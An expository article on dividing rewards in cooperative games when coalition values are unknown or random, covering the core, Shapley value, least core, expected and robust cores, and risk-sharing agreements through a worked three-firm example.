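# Sharing rewards in coalitional games when coalition values are unknown or random

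## Coalition values, stable divisions and the kinds of uncertainty

When several people or firms earn something together, they have to agree on how to split it. Cooperative game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern began in the 1940s, is the mathematical study of such splits. It starts from a list of the amounts that each possible subgroup could earn by itself. With this list, one can check whether a proposed split leaves any subgroup worse off than it would be alone, and calculate each member's share under a given fairness rule.

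The list of coalition values is hard to get. Three partners who have always worked together have no accounts showing what two of them would have made, and if two of them did once work without the third, they may have had a lucky year. Since the 1970s, researchers have adapted the theory to amounts that vary by chance, are unobserved or are only estimated, while keeping most of the older vocabulary.

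### Players, coalitions and blocking

The parties are the players, and n is their number. A coalition is any subset of the players, and the grand coalition N is all of them. The coalition value v(S) is what coalition S can earn on its own, and the function v that gives every coalition's value is the characteristic function. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, did much of the early work. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, took v(S) to be the amount that S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do, and assumed that members can pass money to each other freely. (He also warned that such figures come out too low when outsiders could hurt the coalition only at a real cost to themselves.)

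In an example with three firms, A, B and C, earnings are in thousands of dollars. Each firm alone would earn 0. A and B together would earn 60, A and C 50, B and C 40, and all three 120.

An allocation x is a list of payments, one per player, and x(S) is the total paid to the members of S. An allocation is efficient if x(N) = v(N), so that the players share out exactly what they earned. Suppose the firms consider paying A 20, B 30 and C 70. A and B would receive 50 between them, but they could earn 60 by leaving together, enough for each to gain 5. A coalition blocks an allocation if its members receive less in total than they could earn by themselves as a group (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009, *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*), so AB blocks this one.

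The core is the set of efficient allocations that no coalition blocks. *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (2025) traces the idea to Donald Gillies in 1959. For the three firms, no firm may receive less than 0. A and B together must receive at least 60 of the 120, so C can have at most 60. By the same reasoning, B can have at most 70 and A at most 80. Every split of 120 within those limits is in the core. For example, giving A 80, B 40 and C nothing is stable, and so is giving A nothing and the others 60 each. A group that wants a single division therefore needs a further rule.

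### Marginal vectors and the Shapley value

One way to get a single division is to imagine the players arriving one at a time and to pay each what it adds on arrival. The resulting payments are a marginal vector. If A comes first, then B, then C, A adds 0, B raises the total from 0 to 60, and C raises it from 60 to 120. Three firms can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
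| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 70 | 50 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 40 | 35 |

The average of each player's contributions over all the orders is the Shapley value, here (45, 40, 35). It can also be computed by weighting what a player adds to each coalition by the share of orders in which the player joins that coalition. A arrives first in a third of the orders and adds 0, second after B in a sixth and adds 60, second after C in a sixth and adds 50, and last in a third and adds 80, so A's value is 0 + 10 + 8⅓ + 26⅔ = 45.

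Shapley justified the average as the only efficient rule with three properties, which the lecture notes *Cooperative Games* set out. A player who adds exactly its stand-alone value to every coalition receives that value, two players who always add the same amount receive the same payment, and the payments for two games added together are the sums of the payments for each. The third property, additivity, is useful when earnings vary. If the firms compute the Shapley value separately for each of ten years and average the results, they get the Shapley value of the average year.

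The three-firm game is also convex, meaning that each player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it. A adds 0 on its own, 60 or 50 to one other firm, and 80 to the other two, and B and C likewise add more when more firms are already there. A game is strictly convex if each player always adds more to the larger coalition, by at least some margin. For the three firms the margin is 10, since C adds 50 to A alone and 60 to A and B.

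Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, state the standard result that the marginal vectors of a convex game are the corners of its core. The limits above confirm this for the three firms. On a drawing of all the ways to divide 120, their core is a hexagon whose corners are the six rows of the table. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that the Shapley value of a convex game is the centre of gravity of those corners, so it is also in the core.

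Without convexity, the Shapley value may not be stable. Suppose the three firms together earned only 80, with the other values as before. Each firm arrives last in a third of the orders, so each loses a third of the missing 40 and the Shapley value drops to about (31.7, 26.7, 21.7). A and B would together receive 58.3 but could earn 60 by leaving. Stable divisions still exist, such as (38, 26, 16), so the firms have to decide whether they care more about the fairness properties or about stability.

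### The division with the most slack

Someone worried about defections might prefer the allocation that makes the smallest slack as large as possible, where a coalition's slack is the amount it receives beyond what it could earn alone. If every coalition has a slack of at least s, then AB must receive at least 60 + s, AC at least 50 + s and BC at least 40 + s. Each firm belongs to two of these pairs, so the three pair totals add up to twice 120, or 240. That gives 150 + 3s ≤ 240, so s can be at most 30. At s = 30 the pairs must receive exactly 90, 80 and 70, which leaves 30 for C, 40 for B and 50 for A. The allocation (50, 40, 30) is therefore the only one that gives every coalition a slack of at least 30. The Shapley value gives A and B together a slack of only 25, and an equal split of 40 each gives them 20.

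Game theorists usually state this in terms of the deficit, which is the largest v(S) − x(S) over coalitions other than N. The least core is the set of efficient allocations with the smallest deficit. For the three firms, the smallest deficit is −30, and the least core contains only (50, 40, 30). Definitions differ on whether the deficit can be negative. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) sets negative deficits to zero, so the least core of the three-firm game would be the whole hexagon. *Cooperative Games* allows negative deficits, and the core is non-empty exactly when the smallest deficit is zero or less. The two definitions give the same least core when no stable division exists.

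### When no stable division exists

*Cooperative Games* gives the example of an expedition that has found a treasure, where it takes two people to carry one piece home. With three members, one person alone earns 0, any two earn 1, and all three still earn only 1 because the third has nobody to carry with. However the three divide that 1, the three pair totals add up to 2, since each member belongs to two pairs. Giving every pair at least 1 would require a sum of 3, so some pair always receives less than 1 and can block the division, which means the core is empty.

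Olga Bondareva proved the general condition in the early 1960s, and Shapley proved it in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967), so it is called the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. Each coalition S gets a weight λ(S) between 0 and 1 so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if, for every such choice of weights, the sum of λ(S)v(S) over all coalitions is at most v(N).

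The weights can be read as a timetable. Each player divides one day among coalitions, and coalition S operates for a fraction λ(S) of the day and earns that fraction of its value. The condition is that no timetable earns more than all the players working together all day. If every weight is 0 or 1, the timetable splits the players into separate teams, which is why Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, described balanced collections of coalitions as generalised partitions. In the treasure game, each pair can work for half a day. Every player is then busy all day, and the pairs earn 3 × ½ = 1½, more than the 1 that all three players earn together.

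One direction of the proof is short. If x is in the core, then x(S) is at least v(S) for every coalition S, so the weighted sum of the values is at most the weighted sum of the payments. Each player's payment has total weight 1 in the second sum, so that sum equals x(N), which is v(N). For the other direction, the lecture notes use linear programming duality. The smallest total payment that gives every coalition at least its value equals the largest weighted sum that any timetable can reach. If no timetable's weighted sum exceeds v(N), then v(N) is enough to give every coalition at least its value.

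Bachrach and colleagues considered an outside party, such as a government, that offers the players a subsidy on condition that they all stay together. The cost of stability is the smallest subsidy that would make the core non-empty. By duality, it equals the amount by which the value of the best timetable exceeds v(N), or zero if none does. The treasure game needs a subsidy of ½, which brings the total to 1½, so each member can receive ½ and every pair 1. Without the subsidy, the least core consists of the equal split, ⅓ each, and every pair is ⅓ short. For games in which separate coalitions never lose by merging, Bachrach and colleagues showed that the cost of stability is at most √n − 1 times the value of the grand coalition and can come close to that bound.

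The three firms earn at most 60 if they split into separate teams, and (60 + 50 + 40)/2 = 75 if each pair works together for half a day. No timetable earns more unless all three work together. Since 75 is below their joint value of 120, the cost of stability is zero, and it would stay at zero unless the joint value fell below 75.

### How many numbers the theory needs

A group of n players has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions, which is 7 for three players, 1,023 for ten and more than a billion for thirty.

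Part of the difficulty is computational. According to *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, finding even one core allocation is NP-hard for most games, meaning that no known method keeps the running time manageable as the number of players grows. Harris and colleagues note that even for a moderate number of players, the full list of core conditions does not fit in a computer's memory.

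Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015), in *Learning Cooperative Games*, think that lack of information is a bigger obstacle than computation. Their example is a department head who wants to divide bonuses so that every group of employees receives at least its value. She would have to know what each subset of her staff would have produced without the rest. The three researchers offer no survey of failed applications to support their opinion, but it is hard to dispute, because a faster computer can't tell her what a team that never existed would have earned. The three firms could do all the sums above by hand, but if A and B had never worked without C, the firms still wouldn't know what A and B would earn together.

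Players who know what kind of game they are in can sometimes do without some of the coalition values. If the three firms knew their game to be convex, they would need only v(A), v(AB) and v(ABC) to compute the marginal vector (0, 60, 60), and they could be sure it was stable without learning what AC or BC would earn. For 1-convex games, a division rule called the τ-value depends only on the value of the grand coalition and the values of the coalitions that lack exactly one player, as *1-convex extensions of incomplete cooperative games and the average value* (2021) points out. That is n + 1 values instead of 2ⁿ − 1. But convexity depends on all the coalition values, including the ones nobody has seen, so the players must have some outside reason to believe it holds.

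### Fixed values, known odds and unknown odds

"We don't know what A and B would earn" can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ accordingly.

The amount A and B would earn together may be fixed but unobserved. Harris and colleagues study a case in which an AI system answers a question by drawing on several web pages, and the platform wants to share the resulting reward among the pages' creators. The platform sees the reward for the answer it gave. It can't observe what the answer would have been worth had the system read only some of the pages, so it has to estimate that fixed value, for instance by having another language model act as judge. Other researchers leave the missing values unestimated and call the result an incomplete or partially defined game. In *1-convex extensions of incomplete cooperative games and the average value*, the missing values are never revealed.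 In *A Partially Defined Game with Costs* (2024), the players know what each earns alone and what all earn together, and can pay to learn the rest.

The amount may instead depend on chance, with odds that everybody knows. A and B might earn 40 in a poor year and 80 in a good one, each equally likely. Abraham Charnes and Daniel Granot began this line of work in the 1970s and, as Grabisch and Lorenzini recount, let each v(S) be a random variable with a known distribution. More data would not help the players, since they already know everything that can be known before the year begins. They have to decide what stability means when AB's value is sometimes 40 and sometimes 80. They can ask for an allocation that no coalition blocks on average (the expected core) or one that no coalition blocks in any possible year (the robust core).

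Finally, the amount may depend on chance with odds that nobody knows. *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Tran, Ta and colleagues, 2024) studies this case but assumes that the person dividing the reward knows the grand coalition's average value. *Distributionally robust stability of payoff allocations in stochastic coalitional games* (Pantazis, Franci and colleagues, 2023) also studies it, but takes the grand coalition's value to be certain and lets only the smaller coalitions' values vary. Players in this position may be wrong about the odds, and they may have a bad year even if they are right about them. Collecting more data reduces only their error about the odds.

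Suppose someone watches A and B work together for a year, without the other players, and sees them earn 80. If the pair's value is fixed, it is 80. If the value is random and everyone knows the odds, 80 was the result of a good year and doesn't change what to expect the next year. If the odds are unknown, 80 might be typical or a fluke, and the only way to find out is to observe them again.

### Records, full information and bandit feedback

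Sometimes the only information available is a fixed record of past coalitions and what each one earned. Balcan and colleagues treat such a record as a random sample from some distribution over coalitions, and they assume that each entry is exact. This kind of record is much less suitable for random values than for fixed ones, because each entry is then a single random outcome, and a team that appears once gives no idea of the spread. Even with fixed values, the record covers only the sort of teams that tend to form. Balcan and colleagues therefore aim for allocations that are probably stable, meaning that a coalition drawn from the same distribution is unlikely to block them. If the record contains only pairs, a pair will probably have no good reason to leave, but a group of five could still have one.

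With full-information feedback, the players see the realised value of every coalition in each round. This suits random values with unknown probabilities, since each round adds one observation for every coalition. If the values were fixed, a single round would reveal them all. Tran and colleagues call full-information feedback a strong assumption, and it is for firms that must work together to find out what they earn. It is more reasonable when the uncertainty comes from outside the group. In the set-up of Pantazis and colleagues, every coalition's value is a function of some uncertain quantity, such as the wind speed or the price of electricity. If the players know those functions, they can use one measurement of the wind to work out what each group of turbine owners would have earned that day, including groups that never formed.

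With bandit feedback, the players see only the value of the one coalition tried in that round. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it. Bandit feedback also suits random values with unknown odds in the common case where a coalition has to do the work before anyone can learn what it earns. If A and B spend this quarter working as a pair, nobody finds out what A and C would have made. It fits fixed values too when each test costs money, though one test per coalition is then enough. Unlike the department head with her list of past teams, whoever runs the trials can choose which coalition to try next. The choice matters because trying every coalition once takes seven rounds with three firms and more than a million with twenty.

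## Choosing a stability test when coalition values are random

Suppose the three firms know the odds of each outcome but not the outcome itself. All three together still earn 120 for certain, and each firm alone still earns 0, but each pair now has a good year or a bad year with equal chance, independently of the other pairs. A good year adds 40 to the pair's earlier value and a bad year subtracts 40, so AB earns 100 or 20, AC 90 or 10, and BC 80 or 0. The eight combinations of good and bad years are equally likely, and the pairs' average earnings are still 60, 50 and 40.

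Before the year begins, the firms sign an agreement that pays each of them a fixed amount, though they could have let the payments vary with the outcome. They can judge a division by whether any pair would gain on average by leaving, whether any pair would gain in at least one of the eight cases, or the number of cases in which some pair would gain.

### Stable on average

The expected core contains every division with x(N) = E[v(N)] and x(S) ≥ E[v(S)] for each coalition S, where E is the average over all possible outcomes. The swings cancel in the averages, so the firms' expected core is the same hexagon as before. It includes the Shapley value (45, 40, 35) and also (70, 30, 20), which gives AB 100, AC 90 and BC 50.

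The best argument for this test is that people often have to leave before they know how their own venture will turn out. As Tran and colleagues point out, if a division passes the test, no team that leaves can expect to make all its members better off, however it splits its earnings. The test also needs only each coalition's average value, not the whole distribution. Both Tran and colleagues and Pantazis and colleagues chose the expected core partly because often no division passes stricter tests. The expected core can still be empty, though. If the treasure expedition's values were only averages, its expected core would be empty, like its ordinary core.

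The main objection to the test is that its result doesn't depend on the size of the swings. If the pairs' values moved by 4 instead of 40, no pair would ever earn more alone than under (45, 40, 35). That division gives AB 85, AC 80 and BC 75, but with swings of 40, the pairs can earn 100, 90 and 80 respectively by themselves in a good year. Some pair therefore blocks the division unless all three have a bad year, which means it is blocked in 7 cases out of 8, yet it still passes the test comfortably.

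### Stable in every possible year

The robust core contains the efficient divisions with x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S in every possible realisation, so each coalition gets at least its largest possible value. Tran and colleagues use the name more loosely, for divisions that satisfy the core conditions with high probability. For the three firms, the pairs would need at least 100, 90 and 80, a total of 270. Their payoffs can total only 240, so the robust core is empty.

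An outside subsidy of 15 would fix this. With 135 to share, the firms could choose (55, 45, 35), which gives the pairs exactly 100, 90 and 80. Smaller swings would also fix it. The division (50, 40, 30) gives every pair a slack of 30, so no pair would block it if the swings were 30 or less. If they were exactly 30, this would be the only division in the robust core.

The robust core requires only the range of values each coalition might have, not their probabilities. Doan and Nguyen (2014), in *Robust Stable Payoff Distribution in Stochastic Cooperative Games*, used it for cases in which the total may also vary. They fix each player's share of the total rather than an amount, which is equivalent when the total is always 120. Their first theorem states that the robust core is the core of an ordinary game without randomness, in which each coalition's value is the largest possible v(S)/v(N).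 For the three firms, these values are 100/120 for AB, 90/120 for AC and 80/120 for BC. Any method for finding a core division will then work, although the number of coalitions remains a problem for large groups.

Their second theorem gives an amount of uncertainty that a game can certainly withstand. It applies when each player i adds an uncertain amount between −δ and δ to every coalition it joins, including the grand coalition. Let σ be the largest slack that some efficient division can guarantee to every smaller coalition, which Doan and Nguyen call the stability value, and let y(S) = (v(S) + σ)/v(N). When every y(S) lies between 0 and 1, the robust core is non-empty if

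δ < min{ v(N)/n, σ / max over S of [ |S|(1 − y(S)) + (n − |S|)y(S) ] },

where |S| is the number of players in S. The three firms have σ = 30. The largest value of the square bracket is 17/12, which comes from BC, so the theorem guarantees a non-empty robust core for any δ below about 21.2.

We can work out the exact limit for the firms by hand. A pair's share is largest when both its members do well and the outsider does badly, which gives AB (60 + 2δ)/(120 + δ) of the total. The three pairs' largest shares add up to (150 + 6δ)/(120 + δ). This sum must not exceed 2, so δ can be at most 22.5, slightly above the theorem's limit. Doan and Nguyen found a similar pattern in 10,000 random three-player games. The guaranteed limit was usually not far below the true one, and games with a larger stability value could withstand more uncertainty. But they built all 10,000 games to have a non-empty core,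 and a simulation with only three players shows little about how tight the limit is for larger groups.

One objection to the robust core is that it counts rare outcomes as fully as common ones. If a pair's value followed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the robust core would be empty even with a tiny spread, because the value would have no maximum. The test also takes each coalition's best outcome separately, even if those outcomes can't happen together. Suppose exactly one of the three pairs did well each year. A fixed division would have to cover all three pairs' good values, so the robust core would still be empty.

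A small amount of uncertainty can also leave no stable division. Doan and Nguyen consider votes in which a coalition earns 1 if its members' combined weight reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Stable divisions exist only if some player has a veto, meaning that the others can't win without it. Suppose that three players have weights of 40, 30 and 20 and the threshold is 55. The two smaller players have only 50 together, so the largest has a veto. If surveys estimated each weight to within 2, the smaller players could have at most 54 and the largest would still have a veto. If the error were 3, they might have 56, so the robust core would be empty.

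### Least likely to be blocked

When no division is safe in every case, the firms can choose the division x that maximises P(x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S), the probability that no coalition blocks once the values are realised. Under (70, 30, 20), AB and AC receive exactly what they would earn in a good year. BC receives 50 but would earn 80 in a good year, so it blocks half the time.

No division is stable in more than half of all cases. Stopping every pair from blocking in its good year would require the pairs' shares to total 270, but they can total only 240. So under any division at least one pair receives less than its good-year value, and that pair alone blocks in half of all cases.

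The Shapley value looks fair but does badly here because a pair's slack covers a good year only if it reaches 40. The three pairs' average values add up to 150 and their payments to 240, so the total slack is 90 however the reward is divided. The Shapley value splits it into 25, 30 and 35, none of which is enough. The division (70, 30, 20) gives AB and AC slack of 40 each and leaves BC with 10.

Grabisch and Lorenzini describe a related test by Charnes and Granot, which measures a coalition's dissatisfaction by the probability that its value exceeds its payment. The test selects the payments that make the largest of these probabilities as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Each probability covers only one coalition, and the chance that at least one coalition blocks can be higher. If three pairs each have an independent 10% chance of blocking, the chance that at least one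 blocks is 27%.

Li and Conitzer (2015), in *Cooperative Game Solution Concepts that Maximize Stability under Noise*, studied the joint probability directly. In their model, the grand coalition's value is certain, the payments are fixed, and every other coalition's true value is the organiser's estimate minus random noise. They asked what kinds of noise would make the standard divisions the most stable.

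Their clearest result is for noise that is identical for all coalitions, so that if one coalition's true value is 10 above its estimate, every other coalition's is too. A division is then stable exactly when this common shift is no larger than the smallest slack. Maximising the smallest slack, as the least core does, therefore maximises the chance of stability. If the noise can take any value, only least-core divisions are optimal. The numerical example of Pantazis and colleagues has this kind of noise, since a single random quantity raises every coalition's value by the same amount.

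Independent noise is harder to handle. The probability of stability is then a product with one factor for each coalition. Li and Conitzer showed that the nucleolus does not always maximize this product. The nucleolus is a refinement of the least core that makes the largest v(S) − x(S) as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. In their counterexample, two players earn 2 together and an estimated 0 alone, so the nucleolus is (1, 1). Suppose a slack of 0 is enough half the time, a slack of 1 is enough 70% of the time, and a slack of 2 is always enough. The equal split is stable with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while giving one player everything is stable with probability 0.5. As with the three firms, stability is more likely when one side is fully protected and the other is left exposed.

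They then proved that for any fixed noise distribution with a non-zero density at some point, there is a three-player game in which the nucleolus is not the most stable division. It is the most stable only in a limit, when the organiser becomes ever more confident in the estimates and large errors become rarer extremely quickly compared with small ones. Most organisers with rough estimates are far from that limit, so the limiting result gives them little reason to prefer the nucleolus.

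To see how much the noise matters for the three firms, suppose the swings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 instead of taking two values. The averages stay the same, and single firms still earn 0. For each division, the table gives the chance that some pair blocks it.

| Division (A, B, C) | Independent swings of 40 | Independent normal noise | One normal shock shared by all pairs |
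|---|---|---|---|
| (45, 40, 35) | 87.5% | 54.1% | 26.6% |
| (50, 40, 30) | 87.5% | 53.7% | 22.7% |
| (70, 30, 20) | 50% | 57.6% | 40.1% |
| (120, 0, 0) | 50% | 85.8% | 84.1% |

With normal noise, any extra slack makes a breakdown a little less likely, and it helps most where slack is smallest. The division (50, 40, 30), which spreads the slack evenly, is then best whether the noise is shared or independent. The division (70, 30, 20) does better only because the swings have exactly two sizes. An organiser who is sure of the averages but not of the shape of the distribution therefore can't be sure which division is least likely to break down. The test requires the joint distribution of all the coalition values, which makes it much more demanding than the expected core.

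The last row of the table shows another problem. With two-valued swings, giving everything to A does as well on the test as (70, 30, 20), because BC blocks in its good years either way. The test counts how often a coalition would gain by leaving but ignores how much it would gain. In a good year, B and C would gain 30 by leaving under (70, 30, 20), and 80 if A took everything. The test also doesn't determine which pair should be the one with a reason to leave. The divisions (40, 60, 20) and (40, 30, 50) also survive half the time, and all three are in the expected core, so A's payment could be 70 or 40. The firms could use the expected core to rule out extreme divisions such as (120, 0, 0), but they would still have to choose among these three.

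Li and Conitzer also questioned their own assumption that every coalition's error has the same distribution. A billion-dollar error is less likely for a small company than for a large one, but a 2% error might be about as likely for both. If percentage errors have the same distribution for all coalitions, the best division maximises the smallest ratio of a coalition's payment to its estimated value, instead of the smallest difference. For the three firms this division is (56, 40, 24). It gives AB 96, AC 80 and BC 64, each 1.6 times its estimate, so no pair would block unless its true value were more than 60% above its estimate.

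They also considered errors in only one direction. If a coalition that leaves has to pay some unknown cost, its true value can only be lower than the estimate. Every division in the ordinary core is then stable, and the choice of test matters only if that core is empty.

### Pooling stock when demand is uncertain

A newsvendor buys the day's papers before knowing how many will sell and can't return the rest. Retailers who order stock before they know their demand have the same problem, and they can reduce it by pooling their orders, so that one shop's surplus covers another's shortage. The newsvendor game is about how to share the extra profit from pooling. A coalition's value is its average profit when it orders the best quantity for its combined demand. If each unit costs c and sells for p, the best order is the smallest quantity that covers demand with probability at least (p − c)/p.

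Suppose two shops buy an item for 1 and sell it for 3, and each has customers for 10 or 20 items, with equal chance. Each shop alone should order 20, since it then sells 15 on average and earns 45 − 20 = 25. If the two shops are always busy on the same days, they earn 50 together and gain nothing by pooling. If one is busy exactly when the other is quiet, their combined demand is always 30, so they can order 30 and earn 90 − 30 = 60.

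The value of the pair therefore depends on how the two demands move together, and a shop's own sales records don't show that. Müller and colleagues proved that a stable division always exists when retailers know the joint distribution of all their demands. Doan and Nguyen dropped this assumption because retailers usually collect their sales data separately before they join a coalition. In their version, retailers fall into groups, such as shops in the same area, and know how demand moves together within each group but not across groups. A division is in the robust core if no coalition would earn more on average by leaving, however demand is related across groups.

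The retailers also have to decide how much to order without this information. Doan and Nguyen let each coalition choose the order that gives the highest average profit in the worst case. If each shop knows only its own demand, this order is the sum of what the shops would order alone. The two shops would order 40 and earn 50 on average, however their demands were related. They would avoid the risk of guessing wrong but give up the chance to earn 60.

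There is always a set of shares that no single retailer would refuse, but larger coalitions may still have a reason to leave. Doan and Nguyen proved that the robust core is non-empty if the ratio of cost to price is close enough to 0 or 1. When stock is very cheap, everyone orders enough for the busiest day, and when it is very expensive, everyone orders only what is certain to sell. Average profit then doesn't depend on how the groups' demands are related, so it is no longer uncertain. But pooling across groups adds nothing to profit under these orders, so stability is easier to achieve partly because there is little gain to share.

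They computed the least core for five retailers with a price of 2 and costs between 0 and 2. With full knowledge of the joint demand, the deficit was always zero. With only partial knowledge, it was zero at both ends of the cost range and positive in the middle, so the robust core was empty there. At a given cost, the deficit was largest when the retailers knew only their own demand, smaller when they were split into groups of two, one and two and knew the joint demand within each group, and smaller still with groups of three and two. So the retailers could make an agreement easier to keep by sharing their sales records before they negotiate. But the example uses one artificial demand distribution, so it doesn't show how large the benefit would be for real shops.

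The robust core protects the retailers against wrong beliefs about the probabilities. But because the coalition values in this game are average profits, a group might still look back on a particular day and find that it would have earned more by itself.

### Leaving, repetition and bad years

The choice of test depends mainly on whether players can leave after they see the values. If B and C must decide in January but learn the year's value only in December, they can't act on a good year, because the next year's value is a new draw with an average of 40. The expected core is then the right test if they care only about averages. But if they learn in January that the coming year will be good and can still leave, the test should use the chance of a block in any single year.

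Learning a coalition's value late can also matter if the value lasts. Li and Conitzer give the example of a company that hires a team of strangers on fixed pay. Nobody knows at first what any subgroup could do alone, but the members find out after months of working together, and some may resign to start their own business. Each subgroup's value is random but doesn't change from month to month. In their other example, a coalition leaves because it believes it could earn more, whether or not it is right, so the organiser has to estimate how likely people are to hold such beliefs.

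The choice of test also depends on how costly a departure would be. The firms could make every pair safe with a subsidy of 15, while the best division without a subsidy fails half the time. If a sponsor would lose more than 30 whenever the group broke up, paying the 15 every year would be cheaper on average.

Repetition favours the expected core, provided each year is a new draw. Suppose the firms commit for ten years and then compare their total pay with what they would have earned in separate pairs. AB would have earned 200 plus 80 for each good year. Under (45, 40, 35) it receives 850, so it would regret staying only if it had at least nine good years, which has a probability of about 1.1%. The chance that at least one of the three pairs regrets staying is about 2.2%, compared with 87.5% over a single year. For (70, 30, 20), the chance falls only from 50% to 17%, because BC would regret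 staying if it had at least seven good years. So (70, 30, 20) is the better division for one year, but (45, 40, 35) is better for ten. If the pairs' values were drawn once and then stayed the same, the chance of regret would be the same over ten years as over one.

The choice also depends on who bears the loss in a bad round. A pair that leaves gives up a certain payment for an uncertain one. B and C would earn nothing in half of all years, so if they are cautious, they might stay for less than the 40 they would average on their own. The expected core would then rule out some divisions that they would accept. Nobody inside the group faces this risk if the total is certain to be 120. If the total could fall to 100, fixed payments of 120 would leave a shortfall of 20. A large company or a public funder might cover it, but three small firms would have to take it out of their own payments.

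## Writing the agreement before the outcome is known

If the total can vary and payments are fixed, someone must cover the shortfall in a bad year. The firms could instead agree in advance what each will receive under each outcome. Suppose all three together earn 160 in a good year and 80 in a bad one, with equal probability. The pairs now earn 60, 50 and 40 for certain, and a single firm still earns 0.

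The total still averages 120, so the expected core is the same hexagon as before. Satisfying all three pairs takes a total of at least 75. The total of 160 in a good year is far more than that, but the total of 80 in a bad year is barely enough. In a bad year, C can receive at most 20, because A and B could earn 60 without it. By the same reasoning, B can receive at most 30 and A at most 40.

All four agreements below pay (45, 40, 35) on average.

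| Agreement | Bad year (A, B, C) | Good year (A, B, C) | Pairs that gain by leaving in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments move in proportion to the total | (30, 26.7, 23.3) | (60, 53.3, 46.7) | AB |
| Each firm takes a third of the swing | (31.7, 26.7, 21.7) | (58.3, 53.3, 48.3) | AB |
| A takes the whole swing | (5, 40, 35) | (85, 40, 35) | AB and AC |
| A takes a quarter, B and C three-eighths each | (35, 25, 20) | (55, 55, 50) | none |

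C must bear at least three-eighths of the swing to average 35 and get no more than 20 in a bad year. B must bear at least a quarter and A at least an eighth. C's minimum share is the largest because A and B can earn 60 without C, no matter how bad the year is.

### Promise first, adjust later

Charnes and Granot's method from the 1970s has two steps, which Grabisch and Lorenzini describe in their survey. In the first, before anyone knows the outcome, the players promise each other payments that add up to a chosen quantile of the total. The α-quantile is the smallest amount t such that the total has at least an α chance of being t or less. If α is one half, they promise the median, and a lower α gives a more cautious promise. The three firms' total has only two possible values, so they would promise 80 for any α up to one half and 160 for any higher α, but never the average, 120.

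The players then divide the promised amount using Charnes and Granot's test, which compares the coalitions' chances of beating their promises. A best division always exists, even when no division is stable, but it may not be unique. Here the pairs' earnings are certain, so each pair's chance of beating its promise is either 0 or 1, and every division of 80 that satisfies all three pairs ties for best.

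Granot later adapted the idea of an objection to fit these promises. Player i objects to player j by naming a coalition that includes i but not j and whose members would each be more likely to receive what they have been promised. The promised amounts stay the same, whereas an ordinary objection offers the members more money.

Once the players know the total, they revise the promises to fit it. Granot's rule multiplies every promise by the same factor, which preserves the ratios between the players' payoffs. Charnes and Granot also proposed a more elaborate rule, meant to provoke the fewest objections.

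The simple rule works for some promises but not others. Suppose the firms promise 160 and divide it in the proportions of the Shapley value, which gives (60, 53.3, 46.7). In a good year, no pair gains by leaving. In a bad year, the firms halve these payments, which gives the first row of the table, and A and B leave. If the firms instead promise 80, divide it as (35, 25, 20), and double it to (70, 50, 40) in a good year, no pair gains by leaving in either year.

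With proportional payments, the firms' shares must be stable in a bad year, so they must lie in Doan and Nguyen's robust core. C's share can then be at most a quarter, which limits its average payment to 30. Under the last agreement in the table, C averages 35 and no firm leaves, because C's share of the swing is larger than its share of the average.

### A fixed part and a share of the risk

Charnes and Granot assumed that players are indifferent to risk. In *Cooperative games with stochastic payoffs*, Suijs, Borm and colleagues (1995) dropped that assumption and let each coalition choose among several plans, such as a safe or a risky production schedule. In one application, savers pool their money to buy a more varied portfolio than any of them could afford alone, and must then divide both the return and the risk.

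In their model, an agreement has two lists of numbers. The amounts d add up to the average total, and the risk shares r are at least 0 and add up to 1. If the total turns out to be X, player i receives

dᵢ + rᵢ(X − E[X]).

The agreements in the table all have d = (45, 40, 35) and differ only in r. The last one has r = (1/4, 3/8, 3/8), so in a bad year, when X − E[X] is −40, A receives 45 − 10 = 35. When there are only two possible totals, this formula covers every agreement in which nobody's payment falls when the total rises, but with three or more it leaves some out, such as one that pays A a bonus only in the best year.

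A coalition blocks an agreement if it has a plan and a (d, r) division of its own that every member strictly prefers. Suijs and colleagues first derived a condition for a non-empty core by assuming that each player judges a random payment by one of its quantiles. A cautious player might use the lower quartile and an optimist the upper one. Let w(S) be the highest value that any member of S puts on S's total earnings under any of its plans. The core is non-empty exactly when the ordinary game with values w(S) passes the Bondareva–Shapley test, meaning that no timetable of coalitions earns more than w(N). The test uses the most optimistic member's valuation because the others can hand all the risk to that member.

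If all three firms judge by the lower quartile, each cares only about its payment in a bad year. An agreement is then stable exactly when its bad-year payments are stable, which is true only of the last one in the table. If A switches to the upper quartile, it values the total at 160, and any stable agreement must give A all the risk. The third agreement in the table is then stable when the firms sign it, since A values its part at 85. But in a bad year A would receive 5 and would do better to leave with B or C.

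Suijs and colleagues also give an example in which players earn money by bearing risk. Two players own the same technology, and a third owns the resources. Making the product requires the resources and the technology of one of its two owners, and the sale price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6. Suppose all three players value a random payment at the amount it has a one-third chance of falling below, which is 2 for the sale price. The two technology owners can replace each other, so neither can charge for the technology. In every stable agreement, each of them receives an average payment equal to its share of the risk, which exactly compensates it for bearing that risk. If all three share the risk equally, each technology owner receives 1/3 on average and the resource owner receives 2⅓.

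### How players compare risky payments

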